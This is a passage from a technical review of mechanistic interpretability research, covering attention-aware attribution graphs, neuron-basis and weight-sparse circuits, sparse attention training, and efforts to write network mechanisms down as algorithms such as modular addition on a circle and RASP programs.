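Fixing the attention patterns hides the most important step on many prompts. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the original kind of graph shows "Sally" features promoting the word "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word instead of another. Earlier researchers had worked out this part of induction with head-level experiments. Ameisen and colleagues say the omission makes some of their graphs "essentially useless".

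In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added attention to the graphs. Before normalisation, a head's attention score is the product of the residual stream at the position it attends from, a weight matrix $W_{QK}$, and the residual stream at the position it attends to. If features describe both positions, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

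$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j,$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are activations at the two positions, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. Ranking the pairs shows which combinations make the head attend. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so that a reader knows which heads to examine.

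In the Sally example, the relevant heads look for both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". The researchers selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads and suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features only where these heads use them to determine where to attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead.

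Kamath and colleagues also found a mechanism they had not expected. When Claude Haiku 3.5 is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and others do so if they don't. The heads' outputs then lead to "Yes" or "No". Replacing the "yellow" features with a "red" one in the input to these heads' attention was enough to change the answer to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the one in the question, as someone guessing the algorithm from the task would probably expect. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

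The explanations still have gaps. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attend to the right option through a "correct answer" feature there, but error nodes hide much of how the model identified 1945 as correct. A head's attention to one position also depends on the scores at the others, so explaining a high score at one position doesn't explain why the others scored lower. The method doesn't yet find the important negative effects automatically.

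Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge passes through only one attention layer. This loses an advantage of the original graphs, because effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear and the resulting explanation may apply only to the prompt being studied. Shu and colleagues (2026) instead use complete replacement models, which substitute learned features for the attention layers as well as the MLP blocks. Kamath and colleagues had tried learned replacements for attention, but errors built up across the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. A complete replacement model has to keep those errors small to be useful for reading circuits.

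### Graphs made of neurons

Error nodes exist because learned features reproduce the model imperfectly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by using the model's own MLP neurons. Many researchers had assumed that this would require far too many neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute that belief partly to earlier studies that measured the output of the MLP block, where a final matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before that matrix made circuits about 100 times smaller.

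They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. For example, the model has to prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They also scored the neurons with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when calculating gradients. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them nearly eliminated the behaviour. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features performed about as well as neuron circuits of the same size. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence of sparse neuron computation in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

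This partly contradicts Ameisen and colleagues, who found neurons clearly worse than learned features. In their comparison, they removed neurons whose activation was below a threshold. Arora and colleagues object that neurons should be selected by their effect on the output, as in their own method. But Arora and colleagues didn't train a cross-layer transcoder for the same model, so we still don't know whether its features or neurons give more readable graphs. A circuit with few neurons can also still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges as well, they needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80% faithfulness.

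They then repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, tracing returned 257 neurons. Each neuron had an automatically written description, and they picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups that matched the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activation of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, usually in a way that fitted the group's label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capitals of other states.

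The match that Arora and colleagues call striking is less surprising because they already knew Lindsey and colleagues' categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. They also chose the strength of each intervention separately. The steering results are better evidence than the match, since picking neurons with suitable descriptions doesn't guarantee that they will have the right effect.

The result for a single neuron from the "say a capital" group is more convincing. Arora and colleagues tested the neuron on 50 questions about state capitals, and in most of them, changing its activation alone made the model name the state instead of its capital, so its role isn't specific to Dallas. These results also count against David's view that readable circuits need features spanning several layers, because each neuron belongs to only one layer. But the readable version of the Dallas circuit leaves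 out 234 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

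## Training models so that their circuits are small

Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, not for having circuits small enough for a person to understand in full. Some researchers therefore change the training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and measured how large a circuit each model needs for simple tasks.

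### Keeping most weights at zero

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, most of them with 8 layers and 2,048 channels. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started from a dense model and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few channels, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

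They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In others, it has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, or work out from an earlier line whether a variable holds a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers pruned individual nodes from the model. A node is a neuron, a residual channel that a layer reads or writes, or one channel of a head's query, key or value vector. An edge is a single nonzero weight, so edge counts are not comparable with those for circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks. They used gradient descent to learn an on/off mask for every node, balancing the task loss against the number of nodes kept, and took the smallest circuit that reached a target loss.

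They fix each removed node at its average over the general training data instead of patching between paired prompts. In the set-or-string task, for instance, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies that name.

Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of the dense model with equal pretraining loss. The comparison counts individual weights in both models, so it doesn't measure how the sparse model would compare with a dense one described in learned features.

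### How one model closes a string

After `print("hello`, the model has to choose `")` over `')`. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. In the first MLP block, neuron 985 is positive on both kinds of opening quote. Neuron 460 is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
2. Head 82 in layer 10 uses the signal from neuron 985 as its key and the signal from neuron 460 as its value, through one channel each.
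3. The head's query at the last token is a roughly constant positive number, so the head attends to the position with a large key, which is the opening quote, and skips the text in between.
4. The head copies the value from there to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of the closing double quote, and a negative one that of the single quote.

Here a reader can work out the model's answer from the listed parts, which was not possible with the 68 edges of the Greater-Than circuit. Gao and colleagues found that the circuit still does the task almost perfectly when everything else is ablated. Across the tasks, ablating the circuits and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damages performance. They also used activation patching to check their descriptions of individual nodes. On general Python code, replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by less than a fifth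 as much as zeroing it, so describing the query as constant is a fairly good simplification.

The account covers only what these parts do on this task. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some, but not all, of the nodes keep the same meaning on general code.

### Counting brackets

The researchers put the bracket circuit to a stronger test by using it to predict the model's mistakes. Three residual channels detect opening square brackets. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to all earlier tokens, so it writes the average of this signal to channel 1249, where a larger value means deeper nesting. A head in layer 4 turns that value into a yes-or-no signal, and the model closes two brackets instead of one if the value is high enough.

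Because the circuit counts brackets by averaging, unmatched brackets in an earlier code comment should make a flat list look nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the signal until the list looks flat. Both attacks worked, and the dilution attack also fooled the full, unpruned model and even dense models of similar ability.

Such a short description took some manual work. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed leftover nodes by hand. In the bracket circuit, they also cut components that seemed redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate. They left some components out of the description, including 48 MLP neurons. For the set-or-string task, they explain only the main route, in which one head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to look up the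 type. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language account, states that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. These units are inefficient when the nonzero weights are scattered. On an H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra compute a "terrible cost".

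Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered pretraining loss and made the circuits smaller. Setting more weights to zero at a fixed width also made the circuits smaller, but it made the model worse. Training on more data generally made the models better but their circuits larger.

The researchers have not yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable, and the version presented at the ICML conference in 2026 still describes this as a challenge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists unstable training as a further limitation. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, but they hope to reach roughly the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

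### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

A small circuit that performs well may still differ from the mechanism the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly replicated the finding of smaller circuits. Drori then pruned a model for the nonsensical task of continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun, which the model does do. By deleting nodes that interfere, pruning can therefore create a mechanism that the model never uses.

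Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The two names in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

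Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The results also don't carry over directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Drori concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task, which would remove much of the appeal. This criticism applies less to the bracket circuit than to most, because a prediction about long lists based on that circuit held in the unpruned model. A commenter on Drori's post suggests ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the search can't rely on removing parts whose effects happen to cancel.

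Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each weight matters, without pruning the model. They removed a weight and had a language model write a short rule describing where in the text the predictions changed. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the rule was that the token is "import" or "from". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

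On new text, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's model reliably passed. The fairest comparison is between Drori's sparse and dense models, which have the same architecture. Their figures were 9.6% and 1.5%, respectively. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to describe, but most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it computes.

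Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations instead of the weights. Their 5-layer model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, of which only 8 can be active at a time. For 14 of 15 prompts, they found circuits of at most 50 neurons (median 12) that gave the model's next token at least 95% of its original probability. They searched for the neurons that best preserved the prediction when all others were set to zero, so Drori's criticism may apply here too. They also didn't report circuit sizes for a dense model.

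### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, avoid the cost of starting from scratch by continuing the training of existing models. They add a gate to every link between two token positions in every attention head. The gate between positions $i$ and $j$ opens with probability $\sigma(q_i^{\top} k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training then solves

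$$\min_\theta \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau,$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, $\mathrm{CE}$ is the next-token loss, $\tau$ is the highest loss the researchers will accept, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The pressure to close gates grows while the model is doing better than $\tau$ and eases when it does worse.

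GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. The target losses were slightly higher than the original losses, at 3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for OLMo. OLMo largely kept its benchmark scores. Training on a single H100 GPU took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo.

The sparse models also had smaller circuits, with 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges, depending on the task, when accounting for 90% of the logit difference. In GPT-2, the circuit for copying a sequence of letters shrank from 61 heads to 9.

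Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to read, because fewer heads carry each edge. In the sparse model's graph for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads account for most of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. Identifying the responsible heads took minutes per graph instead of hours. The MLP blocks stay dense, so a reader still needs transcoder features to interpret them.

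### Whether the dense model computes the same way

A sparsely trained model may be readable because it works differently from the model people wanted to understand. Draye and colleagues' measurements support this concern. On the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only 40% to 50%, even though one model started as a copy of the other.

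They reply that they never aimed to preserve the old circuit. They think dense models often spread a simple behaviour over far more parts than it needs, and the extra training is meant to reorganise that behaviour. This is a good answer for anyone willing to replace the original model with the sparse one, which seems realistic for OLMo. For someone who wants to explain the original, the sparse circuit is at best a hypothesis to test.

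Weight-sparse models need too much compute to replace dense ones, so their value depends more on whether the two kinds share mechanisms. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that they do. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points, but different mechanisms could produce this similarity in behaviour. The long-list attack is better evidence because the researchers derived it from the sparse circuit and it then worked on dense models.

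They also tried to link a sparse model directly to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" before each attention and MLP block, which translate activations between the two models. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's output in hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

In a pair of 4-layer models, one sparse and one dense, the researchers picked a channel of the sparse model that tracks the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a double-quoted string, changed the channel to its single-quote value, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The experiments suggest that the dense model represents the quote type in a way the bridge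 can locate. They don't show that it computes the type by the same steps as the sparse model, and they cover only two channels, both chosen by hand.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP block to imitate one of their sparse ones. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. A dense network can therefore approximate a readable computation with individually unreadable neurons, although ordinary dense training may not produce the same arrangement.

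*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) starts from the dense model's weights. The accompanying code rewrites a weight matrix as two sparse ones and treats the coordinates between them as the units of a circuit. It covers all 48 matrices in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, but only single matrices in larger models of up to 3 billion parameters.

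## Writing the roles down as an algorithm

Even a circuit of a dozen nodes doesn't come with a description of the procedure it carries out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". They add that most research addresses only parts of this goal, such as locating features or circuits.

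A list of roles becomes an algorithm once it also specifies:

- the intermediate variables, meaning the quantities that the network works out on the way to its answer;
- which component computes each variable, and where the network stores it;
- the operation that produces each variable from the earlier ones;
- the inputs for which all of this should hold.

Wang and colleagues give a nearly complete algorithm for identifying indirect objects. They describe a variable, the position of the repeated name, and the heads that write, carry and use it, but they don't establish how the heads encode it. The most complete written algorithms come from much simpler models.

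### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 after 112. The model has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and at first only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

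The algorithm turns numbers into angles. Let $P = 113$ and $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, where $k$ is a whole number that sets the frequency. To add $a$ and $b$, the model does the following:

1. The embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, writes the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$ into the residual stream at the two number tokens.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these at the equals sign. Writing $\alpha$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for $w_k b$, the model stores the following along particular directions in the MLP activations:
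$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
together with the matching formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma = w_k c$, the output matrices compute
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma.$$
The weights already contain the values of $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$, so this step is only a weighted sum.
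4. The same matrices add up the results for several frequencies, which gives the logit of $c$.

To see why the right answer gets the highest logit, let $d = a+b-c$. Then $\alpha+\beta-\gamma$ equals $w_k d$, so each term is $\cos(2\pi k d/P)$. If $c$ is right, $d$ is a multiple of $P$, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, its maximum. If $c$ is wrong, $d$ is not a multiple of $P$. Since $P$ is prime and $k$ is between 1 and $P-1$, $kd$ isn't a multiple of $P$ either, so every cosine is below 1.

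Take $P = 5$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$. At $k = 1$, each unit is 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. They add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the angle for 2. The right answer is indeed 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. The cosines for each candidate are:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| $k=2$ | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
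| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency would be enough to pick out the right answer here, but the margin shrinks as the modulus grows. Modulo 113, a single cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.998 for the closest wrong one. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding several cosines widens the gap. The trained model uses five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

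Nanda and colleagues found these quantities in the model. The map from MLP neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The predicted function of $a+b$ explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along each direction. When the researchers replaced the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the model's loss fell, presumably because this removed leftover noise. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably.

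The account has an unusually clear scope because it covers a finite set of pairs. The researchers found broadly similar results with other prime moduli and numbers of layers, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which other training settings produced different mechanisms. The multiplication in step 2, which an MLP has no built-in way to do, also remains partly unexplained. Most of the neurons closely follow products of sines and cosines at a single frequency, but Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) point out in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the computation of the trigonometric identities.

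Researchers may find a short algorithm only if they try the right variables. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier studies found that these networks used all frequencies at once, which suggested a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those studies used the wrong variables. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is $2^3$ and 4 is $2^2$, so their product is $2^5$, which equals 2. When the numbers are described by their exponents, the network's embedding again uses only a few frequencies, and the algorithm is the familiar addition on a circle.

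### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for an algorithm in four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text. They tested each of the four basic operations with prompts such as "226 – 68 =", using only numbers that the models receive as single tokens.

In Llama 3 8B, activation patching gave a circuit of MLP blocks and a few attention heads, with an average faithfulness of 0.96. The main heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token. A simple classifier could read the answer from the last token's activations only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the researchers concluded that the later MLP blocks produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these later layers were enough for high faithfulness.

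Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of those results. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number, when a number has certain digits, or when the two numbers are equal.

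To decide whether a neuron followed one of these rules, the researchers compared the problems the rule covers with an equal number of problems where the neuron had its strongest effect. They counted a match if at least 60% of the problems were the same. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule. This standard is loose, and a neuron can match several rules, so many of the rules are probably only rough descriptions.

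The ablations are better evidence that the rules matter. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy on other problems less. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because several rules support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the problem at hand brought accuracy close to zero, while removing random neurons from the same circuit reduced it much less.

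One could write this up as "find every rule the problem satisfies, add up the logits they contribute, and give the answer with the highest total". This short description relies on a table of about 3,000 neurons for each operation, which contains nearly all of the explanation. To predict Llama 3 8B's mistakes, a reader would also need to know the exact strength of every neuron, because more rule-following neurons applied on average to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but they contributed slightly less to the right answer.

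### The trigonometric account of the same arithmetic

Kantamneni and Tegmark give a much shorter account of addition. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers below 100. They propose that the residual stream represents a number $a$ through nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

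The circle with period 2, for instance, separates odd from even numbers, and the one with period 10 tracks the last digit. They call this combination of a line and four circles a helix.

To test it, they ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number and patched in the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21. Patching in the real activation raised it by 8.34, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. So the helix keeps most of the information about the number that GPT-J uses.

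For GPT-J, they describe the algorithm as follows:

1. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token.
2. MLP blocks 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, with help from a few heads.
3. MLP blocks 19 to 27 and a few heads convert this helix into logits.

The operation in the middle is the least certain part, as in Nanda and colleagues' model. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks use trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this computation either.

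The two accounts are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and its activity also repeats with a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use such periodic features but argue that these are only part of the mechanism.

More importantly, Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that GPT-J first represents the sum as a single variable, which later layers then read. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix for $a+b$ was a better substitute for the last token's activations than a 27-dimensional summary from principal component analysis. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. The helix did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the account may not extend much beyond addition and subtraction.

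An exact version of the trigonometric algorithm would also never make a mistake, whereas GPT-J gets about one sum in five wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their patching experiments only on problems that the model gets right. Their account seems to better describe the variables GPT-J uses for small sums, while the narrow rules explain more about what individual neurons do with those variables. Neither study covers models that split numbers into separate digits and so need extra steps to combine them.

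### One task name, several mechanisms

A written algorithm has to specify which inputs it covers, and these can't be reliably inferred from a dataset's name. Rai and colleagues found a single faithful circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about objects in boxes. Of its edges, 28% were also in both of the circuits found on each task separately, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the box circuit, and 2% were in neither. A single algorithm written for this circuit would therefore combine two algorithms, one for each task.

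Prompts from the same task can cause a similar problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The edges of the first-object and eighth-object circuits also overlapped less than the edges of circuits for neighbouring positions.

Rai and colleagues' solution, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they score every edge and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress this information to 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar values. They then use an existing discovery method to find one circuit for each group.

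In GPT-2 Small, this method sorted a mix of indirect-object prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups, none containing prompts from both tasks. The researchers also tried it on the seven pairs of variants of the same task where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other. At least 87% of the prompts ended up in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. Different circuits clearly explained different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups showed a boundary between variants in two pairs.

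For the other 129 pairs, the results were not consistently clearer than with random groups, and the researchers had given the algorithm the number of variants in advance. The method is therefore most useful for spotting large differences. Prompts that use different edges may also involve the same steps, carried out by different components, so someone still has to interpret each group before deciding whether it needs its own algorithm.

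### Programs as the written form

An algorithm written in English leaves room for vague steps. RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" compares positions, as a head's queries and keys do. "Aggregate" gathers information from the selected positions, and element-wise operations do the work of MLP blocks. In simplified notation, the induction mechanism takes three lines:

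```
previous = aggregate(select(key=position, query=position, key = query - 1), token)
match    = select(key=previous, query=token, key = query)
output   = aggregate(match, token)
```

The first line stores the previous token at each position. The second finds positions where this stored token matches the current token, and the third copies the token at those positions.

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that converts a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know exactly what such a model computes, so they can use it to test interpretability methods. But compiled weights don't look like trained ones, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a step that gives them a more realistic distribution. Friedman and colleagues (2023) instead constrained training so that the learned weights always correspond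 to a valid RASP program.

Recovering a program from a network that somebody trained in the ordinary way is harder. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state after each. Their method, MIPS, works in four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
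2. Simplify its weights without changing what it computes.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and assign each cluster a set of bits or whole numbers. The network then becomes a lookup table.
4. Search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table, and write them as Python code.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. The researchers can therefore read the intermediate variables from the clusters instead of guessing them.

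MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had excluded any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on almost half of the tasks even though it had a perfect network for each one.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from transformers. They first translate the whole model into a version of RASP, with a separate variable for every path through the network. The result is as hard to read as the weights, and its size grows exponentially with depth, so they unfold it in stages and prune the parts that have little effect on the output. Where possible, they also replace learned matrices with simple operations, such as checking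 whether two tokens are equal. They accept the program if, on at least 90% of inputs, its predictions match the model's at every position that training covered.

For models that also work on inputs longer than their training inputs, this often gave short programs, including one that finds the most common token by counting, one that copies by induction, and one that tracks nested brackets. Unlike most circuits, these programs aren't tied to one prompt template or length.

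Extraction failed on models that did not work on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models have more entangled mechanisms that don't resemble programs. That is plausible, but the failure could also come from the method. The translation assumes that the model's normalisation steps can be replaced with linear ones, which the researchers found tends to hold for models that do handle longer inputs.

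Both MIPS and the method of Huang and colleagues have worked only on small networks, each trained on one algorithmic task. The latter also requires GPT-2-style position encodings, which most current language models don't use.

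## Measuring how much behaviour a written algorithm explains

Wang and colleagues found that their indirect-object circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference when all other heads are ablated. This score depends only on which heads are in the circuit, so swapping the labels "name mover" and "duplicate-token head" in the published diagram would not change it. A circuit can therefore be faithful even if the account of what it computes is wrong.

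To test whether a written algorithm describes a network, an experimenter has to derive a prediction from it that would probably fail if the description were wrong. Most tests change the part of the network that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's intermediate variables, then compare the result with what the algorithm implies. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind this approach, including what it means for an algorithm to be a faithful simplification of a network.

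### Swapping a variable in the algorithm and the network

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter makes the same swap in both. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a+b+c$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a+b$, stores $S$ in the output of a particular layer, and then adds $c$. The test works as follows:

1. Pick two inputs, for example 1 + 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 + 6.
2. Run the algorithm on 4 + 5 + 6, which gives $S = 9$. Then run it on 1 + 2 + 3 with $S$ set to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
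3. Run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and save the activation that is supposed to hold $S$. Then run it on 1 + 2 + 3, replace the activation with the saved one, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

The score is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. In this example, 12 isn't the right answer to either sum, so the network is unlikely to produce it unless the activation works like $S$. The network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the activation held only the first number, and 15 if it held the whole sum.

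Some experiments described earlier intervene in this way on a few inputs. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and the model output "Sacramento". Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a stricter test in 2025 by calculating the patched activation from their helix formula instead of copying it from another run.

The experimenter also has to guess where the network stores each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because testing the wrong locations can miss a structure that exists. A failed test is therefore evidence that the variable isn't stored at the tested location, but the algorithm could still be right.

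Distributed alignment search uses training, rather than a guess, to find which directions in an activation behave like the variable when swapped between inputs. The causal-variable track of MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, supplies the variables and compares how well different methods locate them in the model. Distributed alignment search did best. These scores mainly rank search methods. When every method does badly on a variable, the model may not use that variable, or nobody may have looked in the right place.

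Comparing only final outputs is easier but is a weaker test. Huang and colleagues judged their RASP programs this way, so two programs with different intermediate variables could both pass. Their programs have some independent support because they come from simplifying the transformer's weights, but a program that somebody guessed from the task would lack that support.

### Resampling everything that shouldn't matter

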